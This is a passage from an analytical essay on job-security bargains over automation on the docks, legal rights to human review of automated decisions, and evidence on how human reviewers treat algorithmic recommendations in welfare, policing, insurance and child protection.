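At first, employers mechanized too slowly for the union. By 1963 it was complaining that they were using their new freedom to give each man more work instead of buying equipment, and Bridges wanted to make machinery compulsory. The union filed grievances, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches.

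Keesling's figures on what followed come from the employers' association. They count general cargo at full weight and dry bulk cargo, such as grain, at a fifth of its weight.

| West Coast docks | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longshore hours (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

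Hours rose during the first agreement because trade grew faster than productivity, so the wage guarantee was little needed. Hours fell sharply only after 1966, as containers spread, and by then the union had given up the guarantee. The 1966 contract put $34.5 million into the fund over five years, in large part to get older men to leave. A man of 62 or over with 25 years' service could collect $13,000 on retiring, but he lost $83.33 for each month he stayed on after qualifying, up to $3,000.

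The number of registered men fell more slowly than the amount of work. Membership fell by 10 per cent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, while hours fell by 17 per cent. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) takes these figures from a 1979 book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967. The 1973 contract covered about 13,000 men.

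The agreement's share of the productivity gain is hard to determine. Containers would have reached the Pacific without it, and Keesling warns that tons per hour is a crude measure when the mix of cargo keeps changing. The agreement did remove the rules that would have stopped employers from using the new equipment efficiently, without a coastwide strike for more than ten years.

That peace ended in July 1971. The dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days, largely over containers and the lack of guaranteed work, and won a new pay guarantee. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974) lists it as 36 hours' pay a week for eligible Class A men, who were fully registered, and 18 for the Class B men below them. This guarantee had a ceiling too, of $5.2 million a year. The 1973 contract allotted one fifty-second of the annual sum to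 each week. If claims exceeded that amount, payments shrank, but men could recover the difference later in the quarter if other weeks had cost less. The contract also ruled out cuts in the registered workforce except by attrition, unless both sides agreed.

### Royalties and guaranteed income on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, was slower to trade away its work rules. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that others had packed off the pier. The employers offered to compensate regular workers for lost jobs in exchange for the right to use containers freely and set the size of gangs. The union kept its standard gang size and left compensation to arbitrators.

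In November 1960 the arbitrators created the container royalty. Employers in New York had to pay 35 cents to $1 per ton of containerised cargo, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). The money went into a joint fund to make up for lost work, and the two sides had to agree how to share it.

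Gang size took longer to settle, and the ILA struck over it twice. In 1965 the union agreed to cut the general cargo gang from 20 men to 18 in 1966 and 17 in 1967. In return, New York's employers promised eligible men 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. This guarantee became known as the guaranteed annual income, and in 1969 it rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for the full year.

Some other ports guaranteed fewer hours than New York's 2,080. Philadelphia and Baltimore guaranteed 1,800, and Hampton Roads in Virginia started at 1,600. To qualify, a man generally needed 700 hours of work in an earlier year, and he lost part of the guarantee if he refused work. Boston matched New York's hours but excluded anyone who joined the industry after 1 October 1968, so newer men had no guaranteed income if the work ran out.

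Unlike a guarantee to named men, a royalty on cargo continues after the men retire and brings in more money as container traffic grows. The 2004–2010 agreement between the New York Shipping Association and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) still provided for both a container royalty fund and a guaranteed annual income fund. The ILA also continues to defend its claim to particular kinds of work, and its current contract with USMX, the East and Gulf Coast employers' group, devotes an article to clerical jobs.

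The ILWU tried something similar in 1972. Employers agreed to help fund the new pay guarantee by paying $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. Freight companies that used Teamsters union members for this work complained, and a federal judge ruled the charge illegal within months.

Fairley thought the West Coast had done better by cooperating. His figures show that ILA employment fell 35 per cent in the 1960s, from 27,998 to 18,197, while ILWU employment fell 10 per cent. The comparison is shaky because his count probably leaves out much of the Atlantic and Gulf workforce: about 60,000 ILA members struck in 1964. The Pacific ports also benefited from fast-growing trade with Asia.

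### Was it a good bargain?

Trading work rules for job security mostly benefited the people the agreements covered. A veto over machinery loses its value once the employer can manage without the workers who hold it, and the New York printers traded theirs just as the Daily News was showing that it could manage without them. If they had waited, they might have got severance pay instead, like the most junior firemen under Award 282.

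The dockworkers benefited from the change. According to Fairley, the ILWU had had no layoffs by the late 1970s, and machines had taken over much of the heaviest work. Average earnings for Class A men rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977. Prices rose by a little over half in those years, so real earnings rose by about a fifth, for fewer hours of work. Fairley had worked for the union and taken part in the negotiations, but Keesling's data from the employers show a similar trend. The cost of an hour's longshore labour rose from $4.13 in 1960 to $15.53 in 1977, while consumer prices roughly doubled.

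Critics can argue that the union sold its work rules too cheaply. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the San Francisco local history site FoundSF, estimates that the 1960 agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. The employers had put $29 million into the fund, about a seventh of that. Keesling estimates labour savings since 1960 at nearly $4.1 billion, but that figure assumes the ports would have handled all the later cargo at 1960 productivity. Much of that cargo would never have come at the resulting costs. Both comparisons also leave out wage rises, which gave the dockworkers much of their share.

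The more serious complaint is that these agreements left out people who had no vote on them. The 1960 longshore fund covered only men who were already fully registered, and the New York printers' lifetime guarantee covered 1,785 people but not their successors. The longshore labour needed to move a ton of cargo fell from about 72 minutes in 1960 to 13 minutes in 1977. Young people could still join the ILWU because trade was growing and the union had kept its exclusive claim to dock work, but young printers had no such claim to inherit.

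A union leader could reasonably answer that a 20-year-old can choose another trade, but a 55-year-old Linotype operator has spent a working life on a skill that nobody else will pay for. If there was only enough money to protect one of them, it made sense to protect the older worker. This argument is strong for the printers, whose craft was finished, but weaker for the docks, where the industry was growing and could have afforded to treat Class B men and newcomers better.

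### Robot terminals and repair work

In the next big West Coast bargain, in 2008, the ILWU tried to secure work for a later generation. It accepted fully automated terminals, where driverless machines stack and move the containers, in exchange for its members maintaining and repairing the equipment. In the contract, the parties acknowledged that robots would replace some equipment operators and treated repair work as the substitute. During a permit dispute over Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) presented the employers' right to automate as part of a tradition going back to 1960.

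Unlike a lifetime guarantee, a repair job can pass to a new mechanic when the old one retires. But the exchange replaces drivers with mechanics only if the machines need enough repair and the drivers or their successors can learn to do it.

TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal were the first two terminals to automate, and both sides paid for research on the results while negotiating a new contract in 2022. The Pacific Maritime Association funded *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which found that paid ILWU hours rose 31.5 per cent at the two automated terminals between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 per cent at the two ports' conventional terminals. The ILWU funded *Someone Else's Ocean*, by the Los Angeles research group Economic Roundtable, which concluded that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs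 a year at the same terminals in 2020 and 2021.

Both findings could be true because they use different baselines. The employers' study compares hours worked at the terminals with earlier hours there, and total hours can rise when a terminal attracts more cargo, even though each container needs fewer. A count of eliminated jobs compares the terminals with what conventional equipment would have required. Using 2015 as the starting point also helps the employers' case, because the new Long Beach terminal opened in stages from 2016 and may have gained some of its hours from neighbouring terminals that lost cargo to it. Hours per container across the whole harbour would be a fairer measure, with repair work counted separately to show how many of the lost driving hours it had replaced.

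## The legal right to human review, 1978–2026

Printers and dockworkers bargained over work that was about to be automated. The right to human review protects people affected by automated decisions, such as a borrower whose application was rejected or a driver whose account was closed. These people often have no union to bargain for them, so legislatures have put the right into data protection law.

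### From a French law to the GDPR

The right goes back to a French law of January 1978, which followed an outcry over a government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. Article 2 barred judges from relying on a computer-generated personality profile when assessing someone's conduct. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 let people find out what information and reasoning a computer had used against them, and dispute both.

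The EU adopted a version of the rule for public bodies and companies as Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered decisions that significantly affected someone and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Companies could still automate decisions about contracts if they granted the customer's request or had safeguards, such as letting customers give their view.

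In 1992, the European Commission warned in its notes on a draft of the directive that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. But because of the word "solely," Article 15 did not apply once a human made the decision, however much that person relied on the computer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accordingly ruled in 2014 that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank still had to make the final choice.

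### What Article 22 covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and moved the right to Article 22. The article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

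A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, as when an agency refuses a visa or cuts a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of a similarly significant effect: automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment in which no human takes part.

Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

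Businesses depend most on the contract exception, so the meaning of "necessary" matters a great deal. EU regulators interpret it in their guidelines as more than convenient. Automating a decision is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. It may be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy and cannot practically sift them by hand.

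A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 therefore combines two of the guarantees defined earlier. By default, it provides a decision guarantee, because a person must take part in any significant decision. Where an exception lets software decide alone, it provides a review guarantee instead. The guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the article with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

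Lawyers argued for years over whether the article bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in 2023 by treating the article as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it.

### The token human

Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a person for the sake of appearances. If software decides alone, the company must qualify for an exception and usually has to offer human review. If an employee approves the same result, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that neither requirement applies.

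Under the regulators' guidelines, from which the Spanish authority took the phrase "a token gesture", a human who has no influence on the decision does not count. A decision stays within Article 22 if an employee routinely applies the computer's result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) went further in 2019, according to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog. It wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agreed with it and could not show that they had genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions might count as solely automated.

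A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs a record of what they looked at and why they agreed. When the human involvement is real, however, the decision falls outside Article 22, so an applicant wrongly turned down by a conscientious employee has no right under the article to a second review. That applicant may find it just as hard to get the mistake corrected, although businesses can fairly reply that the law was meant to have a person decide and that a person did.

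### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether token human involvement was enough to keep a decision from being solely automated. Uber's systems had flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company had closed their accounts. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff investigated such cases before acting. On appeal, the drivers argued that the decisions were still solely automated.

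*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the appeal court agreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome. These are two of the five conditions of meaningful control, and the court judged them by how Uber worked rather than by job titles.

The court expected Uber to demonstrate meaningful human involvement, so gaps in the company's evidence counted against it. This mattered because the drivers could hardly have shown what happened inside a fraud team they had never spoken to.

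In a related case, six drivers asked Uber how its systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Other drivers brought a similar case against the ride-hailing company Ola. The drivers relied on the GDPR's right of access, which lets people see the data an organisation holds on them. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

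### Credit scores and explanations

Human involvement is harder to judge when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

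The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, borrowers would have nobody to ask about the score. The lender would not know how it had been calculated, and the credit agency would not have to explain it.

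The ruling closes much of the gap that the German court left in 2014, since a signature at the bank no longer protects the agency. But the judges did not define "draws strongly", so a lender that weighs a score with several other factors can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. The right to human intervention also applies to whoever made the automated decision, which here is the agency, so the reviewer can correct a score but cannot grant a loan.

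In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to a person, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough of an explanation.

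The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A customer who learns that the score would have been acceptable without one unpaid bill can check whether the bill was hers. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

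In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. It would rewrite Article 22 to list when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions and the duty to offer human intervention would remain, but a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

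The Commission presents the package as a simplification and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The case for the change to Article 22 is reasonable. With enough staff, a company could have people make almost any decision, so it can never be sure that a court will accept automation as necessary. Someone who applies for a small loan at midnight may also prefer an immediate answer, with a review available if the loan is refused.

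Opponents object that the proposal would change the default. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Turki also reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the amendments to four past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection. Under the new wording, the drivers could still have demanded a review, but they might have had to wait until after their accounts were closed.

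A second amendment may matter more to them because it would give companies broader grounds to refuse access requests that serve a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers in Amsterdam used access requests in much this way. People who cannot find out how a company made a decision are less able to use their right to contest it.

The change to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to have removed the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law.

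### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

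The new articles appear in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision, though the requirement still applies in some cases, mainly those involving sensitive data. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK has therefore dropped most of the guarantee that a human will make the decision but kept the guarantee that a human can review it.

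The act also writes into law the regulators' test for token human involvement, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token reviewers or to accept some of them.

For now the details come from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making (ADM). The human should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The person also needs training in the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take account of the data behind the result. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement.

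The draft also rules out some claims of human involvement that companies are likely to make. Having only designed the system does not count, since design happens long before any decision about an individual. Entering the data does not count either. The involvement must come before the company applies the decision.

Two of the ICO's examples are more permissive. In one, data from a clocking-in system shows that an employee has often been late, and an HR manager reviews it and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager does not ask the employee for an explanation. In the other, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and software rejects the rest. The ICO does not treat this as a decision by the system, because the software is only applying a human's rule. A company might try to apply the same reasoning to a rule that closes any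 account after three failed identity checks.

Human intervention, the review that a person can request after a decision, has similar requirements. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that reviewers should see the original facts and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The company must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The ICO also wants companies to track the results.

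None of this guidance is final. The ICO (2026) found in a draft impact assessment that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently, and in November the regulator still listed its guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow. It will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

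### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency addressed the same problem by defining the technology its rules cover as any that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. National Law Review explains that technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

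The California Privacy Protection Agency's first proposal, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. It would have applied to many systems with a capable human reviewer. The final text excludes those systems, so a business can avoid the rules altogether by employing such a reviewer.

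Businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions, including hiring, firing and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people in advance, explain on request how they used the technology, and in many cases let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to guarantee human review, though the rules do not always require it.

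Colorado set a broader test for when its law applies. The state passed an AI law in May 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). That wording appears to include tools whose recommendations a human adopts, so a company could not avoid the law just by adding a reviewer.

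The new law drops many of the duties in the 2024 version, such as annual reviews and risk management programmes, but the law firm Proskauer says it keeps requirements for human review and reconsideration. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, though Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court. LawFuel reported that a stay prevents the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

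### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is more demanding than any of these laws, though it covers only people who work through digital platforms. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review and should receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. This right covers decisions that an automated system only supported, so workers keep it even if a human was involved at the first stage.

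The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and a platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and progress has been slow. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, August 2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start date for the main Czech provisions. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it. The GDPR is a regulation, so it needs no such step.

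### One closed account under the different rules

Suppose a platform's software detects two sign-ins to a driver's account from different cities within an hour. It flags him as renting the account to someone else and closes it overnight. But the driver made both sign-ins himself, first on his phone and then on a laptop whose network made it appear to be in another city.

If nobody looks at the case, Article 22 of the GDPR applies because the driver has lost his income, and the platform has to show that an exception covers the decision. It will probably claim that catching fraud automatically is necessary for its contract with him. He can answer that an investigator could have checked the sign-ins first. If the platform wins that argument, he can still explain about the laptop and have a person reconsider the decision. Where national law implements the Platform Work Directive, only a person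 could have decided to close the account.

In the UK, the platform does not need an exception to make this decision. It must tell the driver what happened and how to challenge it, and then has a month to respond, which is a long time for someone who lives on weekly earnings. The platform would need a stronger justification if it had identified him by facial recognition, because biometric data used this way counts as sensitive.

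From January 2027, a driver in California could ask how the platform had used the software. Opting out would be little use once his account had closed, so he could appeal to a human only if the platform had chosen to offer that. He could not sue under these rules, which only the privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce.

Suppose an employee approves the closure after looking at the fraud alert for 20 seconds. The platform will say that a person decided, but under the Amsterdam court's reasoning it would have to show that the employee had the information and authority to decide otherwise. The ICO's draft supports the same conclusion. In California, the review would fail the test if the employee ignored other relevant information, though an outsider might find this hard to prove.

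The driver has the least legal protection if a trained investigator opens the whole file, considers the sign-ins and wrongly concludes that he is guilty. The decision then falls outside Article 22, the UK safeguards and California's rules. Of the laws applied here, only the Platform Work Directive would entitle him to have it reviewed.

The table compares what each set of rules asks of the human, using the five conditions of meaningful control.

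| Condition | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | California rules | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Consider all relevant data | Consider the data and factors behind the decision | Review the output and other relevant information | No specific list |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but must act before the decision applies | No minimum | No minimum, but enough staff |
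| Skill | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Know how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it | Authority to override |
| Freedom from penalty | Not mentioned | Not among the listed criteria | Not mentioned | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

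The rules are most similar on authority. The ICO asked for freedom from penalty in 2019 but left it off the list of criteria in its 2026 draft. None of the rules sets a minimum time for each case, though a regulator could decide that a rushed review was not meaningful.

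## What human reviewers do in practice, 2014–2026

Even when a law requires reviewers to have training and authority, they may approve every mistake. Researchers and journalists have studied what reviewers did in job centres, police stations, an insurance company and a child welfare office, and the results vary widely.

### Clerks, police officers and insurance doctors

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the questionnaire had 24 questions, some about facts such as age and education and the rest for a counsellor to ask in an interview. Each answer scored up to 8 points, and a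 higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. People scored 7 points for saying the job centre should find them work, and women scored 1 point for their sex. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third.

People in the third profile could get very little help because they had no right to the ordinary training schemes and subsidised jobs, and job centres rarely ran the special programmes meant for them. They kept free health insurance without having to look for work, so some may have preferred this profile. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, puts a third of Poland's unemployed in this group.

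Officially, the profile was only advice and the clerk made the final decision, but clerks reportedly changed fewer than one result in a hundred. According to HIIG, many treated the computer's result as final, and the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile anyway. Other clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. They could presumably do this by picking a different answer during the interview, without leaving an override in the records. The low rate may therefore hide some human judgment, but applicants could not see or challenge it.

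The clerks deferred to the tool, although 44 per cent of staff called it useless in their daily work in an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government dropped the system a year later.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. Officers answer questions about matters such as weapons and controlling behaviour, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers may overrule the score if the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The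 case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, concludes from the same figure that officers are leaving the decision to the algorithm.

The figure cannot support that conclusion without an estimate of how often the score is wrong, which is hard to establish for a prediction. About 8 per cent of women with a "negligible" score and 14 per cent with a "low" one later reported further harm. Some of those scores may still have been reasonable, since a low risk is not zero. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been scored negligible or low.

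Most women in the system have low scores, which makes this less damning than it looks. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85 per cent of the women in active cases were classed as facing little risk. If that share was typical, the other 15 per cent accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, so a woman in the higher-risk group was more than four times as likely to be killed as one in the lower-risk group, even with the extra protection. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different periods, but it suggests that the score helped to predict risk and that officers would have been wrong to ignore it. It does not show whether they should have raised more of the low scores. Outsiders have had little chance to find out because the interior ministry has seldom let academics use the data, according to the BBC's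 *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

The evidence against the doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, is much stronger. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests the company accepted for it, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to be refused. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the refusals in batches, and one recalled doing 50 in ten seconds.

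Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors had medical training and formal authority to disagree with the company's software, but they lacked information and time. Each month, Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. California has since passed a law about doctors and insurers' software.

Cigna disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that patients had already received the care. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it on cost. Refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously just paid. Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. That is a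 reasonable argument for automatic refusals with a good appeal process, but not for putting a doctor's signature on them.

The appeal process was not very good either. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone opening a file.

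### The Allegheny County call screeners

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that used government records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

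The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong data, including zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and checked what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017. Running this as an experiment would be unethical because it would mean deliberately showing child welfare staff false scores.

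Workers compensated for many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the underscored ones for investigation, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported their choices, as the county accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, but 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

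Workers were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those where the flag was a mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags but also somewhat under 34 per cent of the correct ones. Overriding a correct flag was not necessarily an error, because the score measured only part of what mattered. The caller, for example, might have given details that were in no database.

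The workers took some notice of the tool. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases it flagged, compared with 58 per cent of the cases it would have flagged in the period before it was introduced.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the county's records and hear the caller's account. If the tool had counted a family's history as zero, the worker could find the real history in the database. The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have encouraged workers to check for themselves, though a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner. The researchers could not test which of these conditions mattered. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study contains fewer serious errors than its size suggests.

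Unlike Cigna's doctors, the county's workers had a file to check the result against and the time to read it. The kind of error probably mattered too. Anyone who opens the record can easily see a wrong zero, whereas someone checking a correctly calculated prediction has to judge whether events will turn out differently.

### What the experiments found

Field records seldom show what people would have decided without the software, so researchers also run experiments. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. The study recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants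 were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well or repaid more.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

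The warning did not help, and people followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. People who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians.

The professionals did not follow either AI very much, so automation bias is not a good explanation. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. An inspector looking at override rates would have thought them independent, yet the AI's bias still affected whom they chose.

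The experiment was artificial, with small sums at stake and no feedback on results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real bank. But the 13 participants interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, recommends clearer guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for reviewers on their own performance and possible biases.

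A larger body of experiments measures accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how a decision guarantee usually works in practice.

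People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, measured in Hedges' g, which lets researchers pool studies with different scoring. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On average, an organisation that cared only about performance would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows this difference well because it used the same design for different tasks.

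| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling software that can. Explanations and confidence levels, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average.

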